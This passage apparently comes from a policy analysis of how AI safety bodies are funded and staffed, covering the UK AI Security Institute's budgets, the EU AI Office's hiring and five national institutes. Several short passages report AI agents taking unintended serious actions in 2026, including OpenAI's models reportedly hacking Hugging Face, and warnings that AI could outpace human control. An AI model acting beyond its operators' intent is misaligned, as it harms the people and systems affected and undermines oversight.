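The yearly figures came out more than four months later, when DSIT (2025) published its research plans. The last column below assumes inflation of 3% a year:

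| Financial year | Planned budget | Value in 2025/26 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66.0 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £58.3 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £56.6 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £54.9 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £53.3 million |

The £240 million covers the last four years. It meant a 9% cash cut in the first of those years and, by the fourth, a 19% cut after inflation. Keeping up with inflation from the original £66 million a year would have cost about £284 million over the four years.

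DSIT said the money would "maintain current operations". This could be true if the £66 million included one-time costs, such as equipment. Otherwise the institute would have to do the same work on a smaller annual budget.

The institute was also one of only two of the nine organizations and programs in DSIT's plans that were due to receive less money in 2026/27. The other was Britain's contribution to EU research programs, which fell partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Britain's version of DARPA, was due to grow from £184 million to £400 million over the same four years. Under Wildavsky's idea of a fair share, the institute should have received a small increase like most of the others.

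DSIT called even these sums "a guide" and kept the right to move money away from investments that were not delivering what it expected.

These figures are also plans, and the institute's actual spending in any year is much harder to find. Parliament votes on totals for the whole department, and the institute's £66 million was less than 0.5% of DSIT's capital budget for 2025/26, which includes research. A memorandum to Parliament by DSIT (2026) breaks that budget down into 13 lines, including one for the Met Office (the weather service) but none for the institute.

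### The increase of October 2026

The institute's prospects changed in the summer of 2026. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, and John Healey became chancellor. That summer, AI agents also took serious actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself reported some of these incidents. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament about them on September 7 in *Artificial intelligence update*, and cited the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

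Seven weeks later, the government promised the institute an "additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the pledge to growing concern after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

This was very fast by American standards. OpenAI's July incident happened too late to affect the House committee's spending bill for the US center, but the British chancellor could still respond to it in that autumn's Budget.

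HM Treasury did not state the years alongside the £120 million, and they make a large difference. Here is what the institute would receive if the government kept the existing £60 million a year and spread the new money evenly:

| Years covered by the £120 million | Extra per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million |
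| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60 million | £120 million, then back to £60 million |

In each case the institute would receive £360 million over the four years instead of £240 million. But in the last case its budget would double and then halve, which would make it risky to hire permanent staff with the new money.

The word "additional" implies that the £120 million comes on top of the £240 million, but it doesn't show whether the new money was taken from another program. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that all the Budget's policies are "fully funded over the forecast", but that describes the government's finances as a whole.

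The government has also announced the money more than once. The Treasury did so on October 24, and Healey included it in the Budget on October 28. On November 30, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said the Budget had put "another £500 million" into testing advanced AI, cyber defenses and protecting public services. That total presumably includes the institute's £120 million. Adding up the announcements would count the same money several times, and assuming the £500 million is all for testing AI would overstate the institute's share about fourfold.

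Some of the rest is for new bodies that may compete with the institute. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that £40 million will go to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The unit will probably try to hire many of the same specialists as the institute.

The institute passes the funded test because the original £100 million was an identified sum that ran into its first full financial year, 2024/25. Whether it passes the sustained test depends on how much of the £100 million was for that year. If half was, the institute needed £51.5 million in 2025/26 and £53.0 million in 2026/27 to keep up with 3% inflation, and its planned budget was higher in both years. It would fail only if it had more than about £56.6 million for 2024/25 and received none of the new money this year.

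Starting from the £66 million of 2025/26 would change the result. The institute would then need £68.0 million this year and £70.0 million next year, so it would fall short without at least £8 million of the new money this year and £10 million next year.

### Staff and pay

The government said in May 2024 that the institute had more than 30 technical staff, and by 2025 the institute reported more than 100. Neither source said how many posts were planned, so we can't tell from these figures whether the institute passes the staffed test. They do show that it spent a good part of its early money on staff.

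The institute could do this partly because it pays more than most of the civil service. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers and engineers between about £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of the range, about half the pay was a "technical talent allowance" on top of a normal civil service salary. The best-known AI companies pay far more, but the allowance narrows the gap without changing pay scales elsewhere in government.

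Salaries for technical staff are probably a fairly small part of the budget. A hundred people on £145,000 would cost £14.5 million before pensions and taxes, or 22% of the £66 million budget. The rest has to cover everything else, including other staff, computing and research grants. The institute could therefore absorb a 9% cut, at least for a while, by awarding fewer grants or using less computing rather than dismissing researchers.

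The institute's leadership has also been fairly stable. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had been promoted to vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street and now works for a Labour government. The US center, by contrast, lost two directors in 2026 alone.

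On November 29, 2026, de Zoete and the other director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the risks of advanced AI. The institute published the letter the next day at Burnham's request. The directors warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of MPs, as transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In one, the directors wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models, and in the other, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Neither passage mentions the institute's budget or staff.

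The letter and a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which Burnham said AI had probably assisted, both came a month after the Budget, so neither can explain the £120 million. Both could help the institute argue for more money, which it will probably need to do because Burnham has just given it more work. It is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, help AI companies with independent testing, and share its expertise with other countries. When the Prime Minister's Office announced these tasks, it mentioned the Budget's funding again but announced no new money for the institute.

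### An institute without a law

The institute has no founding law, although ministers once planned one. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said that a future AI law would make it an arm's-length body and give it more independence from ministers. Four months later, Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation*, told Parliament that the government still wanted to legislate on the most powerful models.

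The plan then faded. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). When a member of the House of Lords asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd described the institute's scientific research (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's program for the new parliamentary session, in May 2026, contained no AI bill (Joe Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

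Because the institute has no basis in law, a prime minister can move it at will. Burnham did so almost at once, abolishing DSIT in July 2026 and moving the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, expected the reorganization to take a year, which he called "an eternity in AI". At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

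The new position brings the institute closer to the person with the most power over its budget. But it also ties it more closely to one prime minister's interests, and Burnham's successor may care less about AI.

The government dropped its plan for a law and later promised the institute more money. This is some evidence against the view that legal design decides which bodies keep their funding. It fits better with the argument of Moe and Caldwell, who expected legal protection to matter less in parliamentary systems.

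### Why did it keep its money?

The new Labour government, looking for savings, canceled the Edinburgh supercomputer but kept the institute. Both were Conservative AI projects in the same department. By August 2024 the institute had staff, tests under way and money to pay for them, while the supercomputer was still a plan. This suggests that the large first sum helped the institute survive, because it had already become part of the base budget. But canceling the supercomputer also saved much more money than closing the institute would have, and in June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer.

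The base can explain why Labour kept the institute, but not what happened to its budget afterwards. The budget was cut by 9% in 2026/27, and within months there was a promise to raise the four-year total by half. An incrementalist would have expected a small increase that year.

The multi-year settlement can't explain why the institute survived the change of party, because the settlement came later. That autumn the new government set budgets for a single year, 2025/26, and the institute had to get through that round and then the spending review. The settlement may have mattered more when Burnham took over, because it meant the institute would receive £60 million a year unless somebody decided otherwise, even though its department no longer existed.

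The institute's **technical work** is easy for ministers and companies to see. The AI Security Institute has released its testing software for anyone to use, and in the first half of 2026 it published a new benchmark and extended its work with Germany and Australia. In a May 2026 debate, a minister praised it as one of the few labs to have worked with all the leading AI companies. Carpenter thought this kind of reputation would protect an agency, and it probably helped when Narayan and Burnham needed someone to explain the summer's incidents. But the institute was already well known in 2025, when DSIT planned to cut it. Money and reputation also reinforce each other, since the institute could not have done as much work worth praising on £10 million a year.

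**Pay flexibility** is hard to treat as a separate cause. Higher pay helps the institute hire good researchers, whose work may then win it support, but the Treasury has no reason to fund a body just for paying well.

There is better evidence for **support in both main parties**. Burnham told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". A prime minister who wanted to close or shrink it would be unlikely to say this. Skeptics would expect a new government to neglect its predecessor's project. But Labour also created its own announcements about the institute, including a new name, a £240 million commitment that was really a cut, and then the £120 million. Cross-party support is also easier to keep when a body is cheap. The institute costs £60 million a year, so closing it would save very little, and doing so might look reckless after the next incident.

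**Luck in timing** explains the October increase better than the other explanations do. The incidents happened just as a new prime minister and chancellor were preparing their first Budget. Burnham also had a reason to want a strong institute, because Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of its agenda. He will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). The same incidents would have missed the Budget if they had happened in November 2026, and might have saved the institute from the cut if they had happened in early 2025.

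The UK institute had a large base, good researchers, higher pay and supporters in both parties all at once, so its history can't show what would have happened without one of them. Testing the effect of each would require comparing the institute with similar bodies that had only some of these advantages.

The next spending review will show whether the October increase lasts. If the Treasury starts negotiations from £90 million or more a year, the increase will have become part of the institute's baseline budget. If it starts from £60 million, the institute will have to win the increase again, possibly after the G20 summit and with no recent incident to strengthen its case.

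## From money to staff: the EU AI Office and five national institutes

The UK institute could fill technical posts partly because it was allowed to pay well above normal civil service rates, which most public bodies are not. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act on the companies that build the most capable models, has to hire under the European Commission's ordinary rules. It took about two years to reach the size the Commission had planned, and it still has few people working on its hardest tasks.

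### Why a funded post can stay empty

Low pay is the most obvious reason. AI Office vacancies in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and EU staff pay little tax. An academic might be happy with that, but technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars. The Commission's rigid pay scales also give managers little room to raise an offer.

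Some experts accept the lower pay. The AI Office hired one researcher from Oxford, one person from Google and one from the UK institute. At least two AI Office staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

Nationality rules shrink the pool of candidates. Commission staff must be EU citizens. There is also political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer he doubted this was a formal rule. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few AI experts are European nationals, and that those in demand often prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. The UK institute, by contrast, can consider nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Posts with access to classified material also require a security clearance, which takes time and can rule out people who have recently lived abroad.

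Recruitment is also slow. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), published in July, invites applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027. Candidates must express interest in the job and also register in a central database. When a vacancy arises, officials search the database, and the best matches may have to take multiple-choice tests and attend an interview. Passing the tests does not guarantee an offer. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

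Senior posts took even longer. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*, from the think tank CFG, reported that the Commission had not appointed a head of AI safety or a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into setting up the office. The Commission advertised the adviser's post in late 2024. Euronews (2025) reported in May that recruitment was still under way, less than three months before the rules on general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) took effect. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, to the post.

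The effect of slow recruitment depends on how long people stay. If a post takes *r* months to fill and each new employee stays for *s* months, the post is empty for a share *r*/(*r* + *s*) of the time. This assumes that recruitment starts only when the previous person leaves:

| Months to fill a post | Months a person stays | Share of time the post is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 8% |
| 9 | 36 | 20% |
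| 9 | 24 | 27% |
| 12 | 24 | 33% |

An office that takes nine months to hire and keeps people for three years fills four fifths of its posts on average, so it only just passes the staffed test. If people leave after two years, it fails, even with a full budget and plenty of good applicants. Limited "tours of duty", which the US president's science adviser favors, therefore need very fast hiring to work.

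Short contracts discourage applicants and make people leave sooner. The 40 AI Office posts have one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. The Commission has reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment because the posts depend on the 2027 budget and the next seven-year spending framework. Someone who moved to Brussels in mid-2027 would need a first extension in mid-2028, a few months into that framework.

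A hiring freeze can stop recruitment altogether. President Trump froze most civilian hiring in the US government from January to October 2025.

### Is the AI Office fully staffed?

The Commission announced the AI Office in January 2024. The Commission planned a staff of about 100, with 80 from outside and 20 transferred from within. *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) reported these figures from the minutes of a meeting with diplomats. By May, when the Commission presented the office's structure, the plan had grown to more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*.

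At the end of 2024 the office had about 85 people, about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act, according to Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was arguing for a much bigger office. In 2025 the staff passed 125, and the office said it would recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It seems to have missed that target. In 2026, before the enforcement powers began, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

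The office reached its planned size about two years after the Commission set it. But the total includes people who don't work on enforcement, because the office's six units include one for robotics research, one for health and one for "societal good", according to the European Commission. The two units that do most of the enforcement, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, had 71 people between them when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

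Whether the office passes the staffed test depends on which plan we use:

| Planned staff | Where the number comes from | Staff in 2026 | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in the whole office | Commission, January 2024 | 140 | 140% |
| 140 in the whole office | Commission, May 2024 | 140 | 100% |
| 160 in the whole office | Commission, 2025 | 140 | 88% |
| 111 in the two enforcement units | Current staff plus the 40 posts for 2027 | 71 | 64% |
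| 200 in the two enforcement units | Voss | 71 | 36% |

The office comfortably meets every staffing plan the Commission has made for the office as a whole. The fourth row is a little unfair, because the Commission doesn't intend to fill those 40 posts until 2027. The last row compares the office with what a critic thinks it needs, which is reasonable but doesn't test whether the government kept its promise.

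Sources differ on the size of the safety unit, which tests the most advanced models. Stan (2026) reported 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, a few days before the enforcement powers began, although Virkkunen had already said the unit had over 40. By early October the usual figure was about 40. The gap may come from different dates or from whether staff on loan were counted, and it's too small to affect the overall assessment. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website.

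The AI Office's enforcement staff has grown faster than the rest of the office. If Voss's figures are comparable with the Commission's, the number of people working on the AI Act rose from about 30 to 71 in less than two years, and their share of the office rose from roughly a third to a half. This suggests that hiring rules slowed the office's growth but didn't stop it, and that the office is now limited mainly by the number of posts the Commission has given it.

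### New people paid with old money

When the Commission presented its plan in early 2024, Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked where the money would come from. The Commission replied that the 2021 to 2027 spending framework had no extra money for the AI Office. It would instead move money within Digital Europe, a program that funds projects in areas such as cybersecurity and supercomputing. Transformer, citing CFG's figures, puts the office's starting budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million Britain announced for its taskforce.

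The money is hard to follow after that. The founding decision, published in February (European Commission, 2024), states that the AI Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, which would have its own budget line and a detailed annex. The AI Office is instead one directorate of the Commission's digital department, and at least three kinds of budget line pay for it. Digital Europe's AI line covers its projects, a support line in the same program covers contract staff, and the Commission's administrative budget covers permanent officials. All three also pay for other things, so the EU budget doesn't show the office's total. This makes the funded test hard to apply, even though the office clearly has money.

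The same method of funding came up again in November 2025, when the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act known as the AI omnibus. Among other changes, they make the office responsible for AI systems, such as chatbots, whose developer also built the underlying model. The Commission estimated that the extra duties would need 53 full-time staff, of whom 15 would come from the office's existing staff and 38 would be new. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* mistakenly described all 53 as new hires.

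The money for the 38 was also to come from existing funds. The Commission planned to take €2.6 million from Digital Europe's support line for 2026 and €6.3 million from the program's AI line for 2027. In its costing, the Commission said such transfers could cover the whole expansion.

It also shows why the Commission prefers contract staff. The 48 contract agents and national experts in the estimate (10 of them already in the office) would cost about €101,000 each a year, and the five permanent officials about €188,000 each. The office can have almost two people on short contracts for the cost of one official who is likely to stay.

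The wider duties applied from August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The 40 contract posts the Commission advertised in July are probably the 38 from its estimate, rounded up. If so, the duties began at least five months before the new staff could arrive, although the estimate assumed they would be at work for half of 2026.

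Those posts also needed money from the 2027 budget. Negotiators agreed on a text in November, published as the Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026). The Council had wanted to cut one item for managing the Horizon Europe research program from €89.7 million to €77.4 million, but the joint text kept the full amount, as Parliament wanted. Digital Europe's support line is a similar kind of spending, so this is a mildly good sign for the AI Office's contract staff, although the office's own share depends on the Commission.

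A new office can have new staff without new money. Four fifths of the AI Office's original 100 staff were supposed to come from outside the Commission, but the money came from existing programs. It is unknown how many of its present staff were already doing the same work under another name. A government can also do the reverse, by adding money to an office whose staff only change their job titles.

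Cybersecurity, supercomputing and AI projects under Digital Europe lost money to the EU AI Office. This matters for a forecast because their supporters may want the money back when the EU negotiates its next budget framework. The office has not yet had to defend its budget in such a negotiation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described this as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The office can now demand documents, test a model, require access to it and order a company to fix a problem. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

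The office soon used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers and concerns from companies that build on other companies' models. A panel of 60 independent experts provides knowledge that the office lacks, but they are advisers rather than staff, so they shouldn't count toward the staffed test.

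After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement. Voss said enforcement was below the level he wanted. Voss and Uuk had both been asking for a larger AI Office before the incident. More staff might not have helped much in this case, because the AI Act generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model, which left the office's authority over the incident unclear.

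Pay, nationality rules and the size of the first budget seem to have mattered more for staffing than a strong law. The UK institute, which has no founding law, had about 250 people in August 2025, when the AI Office had about half as many. There is some support for the legal-design view, which predicts that a strong law will bring staff. The AI Act gave the office duties that the Commission can't drop without a new law, and the number of enforcement staff more than doubled as the deadline approached.

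### National authorities: named, but funded?

The AI Office enforces only part of the AI Act. National governments must supervise most other AI systems, including those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. The Act required each of the 27 member states to name at least two kinds of authority by August 2, 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are in use or on sale. A notifying authority approves the organizations that certify high-risk systems. Each state must also choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact.

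*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that some governments had not formally named their authorities a week before the deadline. In September 2025, Ireland named 15 authorities and described itself as one of the few member states that were fully ready (Euronews, 2025). By March 2026, only eight countries had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

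The most complete count comes from the tracker artificialintelligenceact.eu, which gives the position on June 17, 2026:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Named both kinds of authority | 9 |
| Named one, announced a choice or had a law pending | 12 |
| Named neither | 6 |

More than ten months after the deadline, therefore, only a third of the member states had done what the law required. At most nine met the deadline, unless a government named its authorities on time and later withdrew them. Some governments have probably caught up since June. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research center, also tracks the authorities.

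The number of member states that have funded their authorities is unknown. The Act requires authorities to have adequate money and staff but doesn't set an amount, and a government can comply on paper by giving the job to an existing regulator. Most of Ireland's 15 authorities are existing regulators. Such a regulator can start work at once and already knows the companies it supervises. But unless it gets more money, it has to take staff time for AI from its other work.

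Governments did have to report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff by the same deadline, and must report again every two years. If the Commission published these reports, outsiders could apply the funded and staffed tests to all 27 countries.

The omnibus removed some of the urgency by postponing the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A finance ministry could therefore reasonably question paying for inspectors 16 months early. However, the bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and the rules on labeling AI-generated content since August 2026. It was unclear who would enforce these bans and rules in the six countries that had no authority in June.

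### Five national institutes

Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia have all announced AI safety institutes. None of the five has a job like the AI Office's. They do research, test models and advise their governments, so no fixed legal deadline forces them to hire. Here is what each government announced and what is known about the result. Some of the governments may have published figures for the cells marked "unknown", and the dates in the last column matter because several of these bodies were still changing:

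| Country | Announced | Sum in the enacted budget | Staff | Share on loan | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | April 2024: C$50 million over five years | Yearly sums unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Opened in November 2024; still open after the April 2025 election |
| Japan | December 2023: sum unknown | Unknown | About 30 in late 2025 | Unknown, but includes people from other bodies | December 2025: government planned a large expansion |
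| South Korea | May 2024: sum unknown | Unknown | About 30 planned; actual number unknown | Unknown | Opened in November 2024; has had a basis in law since January 2026 |
| India | January 2025: no separate sum known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; partner institutions do much of the work | November 2025: national guidelines gave it a role in testing and research |
| Australia | November 2025: A$29.9 million | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Due to open in early 2026 |

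The table has too many unknowns to rank the five countries. It shows that governments announce opening dates much more readily than yearly budgets, and that the share of staff on loan, which matters a lot for an institute's future, is the hardest figure to find.

**Canada** is the only one of the five countries whose government specified from the start how much money its institute would get and over what period. The C$50 million appeared in the 2024 budget as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power. The institute's share was about 2%. It opened seven months later inside the federal industry department.

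Canada's institute avoided much of the hiring problem by paying other organizations to do the research. CIFAR, a research charity, funds projects by university researchers, and the National Research Council, the government's research agency, works on projects the government chooses. A professor with a grant can start quickly, and the university keeps paying their salary. But most of the expertise stays outside the institute, and if the grants stop, the researchers will move to other topics.

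The institute passes the funded test because the budget that announced it contained an identified sum. It would fail the sustained test if the government divided C$50 million evenly over five years, because 3% inflation would reduce the value of the last C$10 million payment to about C$8.9 million in first-year prices. Any fixed sum paid in equal installments fails this test when prices are rising, even if the government pays every dollar. The institute could still pass if the government planned smaller payments at the start and larger ones later.

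The same Canadian budget shows the risk of funding an office before passing the law it is meant to enforce. It set aside C$5.1 million for an AI and data commissioner, but the AI bill the commissioner would have enforced died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The safety institute, which needed no law of its own, survived. The US Chemical Safety Board had the opposite problem, going seven years with a law but no money.

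The institute's next difficulty will probably be government-wide staff cuts. In its 2025 budget, Canada's government planned to reduce the federal public service to about 330,000 people by 2028/29, roughly 10% below its peak. The institute's five-year funding also runs out around then. A department that must cut posts may find it easiest not to renew those with temporary funding.

**Japan** opened its institute in February 2024, two months after the prime minister announced it, which was much faster than any other country in the table. It could do this because it put the institute inside an existing body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and drew on people from other parts of government, research institutes and companies.

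Nearly two years later, the institute was still small, with about 30 people. In December 2025 the government reportedly planned to double that number soon and eventually reach about 200, close to the size of the UK institute. With 30 people in 30 planned posts, the institute passes the staffed test. If the plan becomes 200 posts, the same 30 people fill 15% of them, and the institute fails until it hires at least 130 more. A government that expands its plans can therefore look worse for a while than one that never planned to expand, so the number of staff is worth reporting next to the percentage.

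Other Japanese agencies could lend the institute 30 people without much trouble, but they may not be able to spare 200 with the right skills. The institute would probably have to recruit most of the 200 itself, at salaries that compete with what companies pay.

South Korea also started its safety institute inside an existing government-funded laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, then gave the institute a basis in law. The Act lets the science minister run such an institute and the government help pay for it, but doesn't require any particular sum. If the institute's yearly budgets before and after 2026 became public, comparing them would help show whether a law brings money.

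India chose a "hub and spoke" design for its institute, in which a small central team coordinates work at universities and other institutions. The institute is part of a national AI program with a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees over five years. Of this, 204.6 million rupees (about $2.4 million, or 0.2%) is for safe and trusted AI. Even if the institute received all of that money, it would have about $500,000 a year and would have to borrow staff from other institutions.

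Australia signed a statement on cooperation between AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but did not announce its own institute until 18 months later. In the meantime, a government department represented it in the international network. Signing a summit declaration therefore did not show that a country had an institute, let alone one with a budget.

### The case for and against borrowed staff

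Borrowing staff is the quickest way around most obstacles to hiring. An official on loan already has a salary, a contract and often a security clearance, so the new body doesn't need to advertise a post or wait for tests. Japan opened its institute within two months with borrowed staff, and the Chemical Safety Board relied on borrowed investigators in its first weeks.

Staff on loan can also bring knowledge that outside recruits lack. The AI Office needs people who can build a legal case that holds up in court, and the Commission already has officials who have done this under its competition and online platform laws. An AI researcher from a company would take years to learn this. Officials on loan from national governments know the authorities that the office has to work with. After they return home, they may support the office within their ministries, which could help it in later budget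 negotiations.

The main argument against borrowing staff is that it can leave an office with a base budget too small to replace them. Suppose a testing office has 20 people, each costing $250,000 a year, and 12 of them are on loan from agencies that still pay their salaries. The staff cost $5 million in total, but the office's own budget includes only $2 million for the other eight. If the 12 return to their agencies after two years, the office needs a 150% budget increase to replace them. At the 5% annual growth an incrementalist would expect, that would take about 19 years.

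Who pays for the loan therefore matters more than where the person comes from. If the office reimburses the home agencies, its own budget includes all $5 million, and it can use the same money to hire replacements. Arrangements vary. When a national government lends an expert to the Commission, for example, it normally keeps paying the salary, and the Commission pays an allowance. As a result, the AI Office's budget understates the cost of its work by the amount of those salaries.

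Loans also give other bodies control over an office's staff. After a serious AI incident, a cybersecurity agency might recall its experts just when the testing office needs them most. Staff on loan from a company have a conflict of interest if they have to test their employer's models or a competitor's. Borrowed staff make headcounts unreliable too, because the lender and the borrower can both count the same person.

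No study has compared borrowed and permanent staff across AI bodies, so the evidence comes from single cases. Borrowing worked well for the Chemical Safety Board because it already had its own appropriation and was recruiting its own staff at the same time. An office that borrows staff because it has no budget is in a much weaker position, even if the two offices look the same when they open.

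## Signals of follow-through and how to make a forecast

A forecaster can often tell whether a new office is likely to keep its money and fill its posts by checking a few facts, some of which are known only after a budget or two. The table ranks ten signals at three points in time, with 1 as the most useful. The ranks are judgments based on the case histories, because governments have founded too few AI bodies for a statistical estimate.

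| Signal | At the announcement | After the first budget | After the second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named sum in an enacted budget | Usually not known yet | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-year settlement | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Size of the first appropriation | Usually not known yet | 3 | 9 |
| Support across parties | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hiring authority | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| New money | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Permanent director | 8 | 7 | 5 |
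| Duties that companies or other agencies depend on | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Founding law | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Recent shock | 7 | 10 | 10 |

### What the money shows

A named sum in an enacted budget is the best signal once it exists. The funded test requires one, and it gives the body a baseline to defend the next year. The Chemical Safety Board could not open without one, and the US center has received the same $10 million every year since its first. A named sum is strong evidence, but the wording matters. The fiscal 2026 agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to" $10 million, which is only a maximum. An agency may also fail to spend what it has. The Stand Up for Science Foundation describes growing concern in Congress about science agencies that delay or redirect appropriated money, and the Senate's drafts for fiscal 2027 would make agencies report more about their spending plans.

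The best signal on the day of an announcement is a sum that the finance ministry has approved for several years. After the prime minister abolished its department, the UK institute was still due to receive £60 million a year, because nobody had to renew the money. But this is only one case, and the department had called the figures only "a guide". A large total can also hide a cut, as the £240 million did, so the yearly amounts matter more. This signal seldom exists in the United States, where Congress decides most such sums one year at a time.

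The size of the first appropriation predicts later budgets because programs that start with more money usually continue to get more, as incrementalists expect. This signal is misleading if much of the first sum pays for computers or other one-time purchases. It is of little use after the second budget, because the second sum is a better guide to the third.

New money matters because a department that funds an office from its existing budget has to take the money from programs with their own supporters. The EU AI Office reached its planned size on transferred money, so a body can manage without new money at first, but the office has not yet been through a negotiation over the EU's seven-year budget. Governments also use the term "new money" loosely, as with Britain's "additional" £120 million.

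### What staff, duties and supporters add

Hiring authority matters most for the staffed test. The UK institute, which can pay a large allowance on top of civil service salaries, had about twice the AI Office's staff in August 2025. Part of that gap comes from the institute's larger budget, so the evidence is only moderate. Legal permission to hire also doesn't provide money for salaries, and it may cover only a few posts, such as the 15 in the House bill for the US center.

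Appointing a permanent director is a weak early sign of follow-through, because it is the easiest post to fill. Almost every large US agency named a chief AI officer in 2024, and most of those officers already had another job. A vacancy that lasts beyond the first budget is more informative, since few candidates will join an office if they don't know who will run it. However, cause and effect are hard to separate, because an uncertain budget also makes it harder to find a director.

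A government body's duties protect it if others can't proceed without its work. A company that needs a regulator's approval to sell a product will complain when the regulator has no staff, whereas it can skip a voluntary test. In Lewis's model, regulatory agencies were about twice as likely as other agencies to last 50 years. The AI Office's enforcement staff more than doubled as its legal deadline approached.

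However, lawmakers can add duties without paying for them. For example, according to the record published by House Science Committee Republicans, members at the June committee meeting on the US center's founding bill adopted three amendments that gave the center new work: developing standards for AI agents, studying how to explain what models do, and tracking how far AI can carry out AI research by itself. They withdrew all three amendments on money or hiring.

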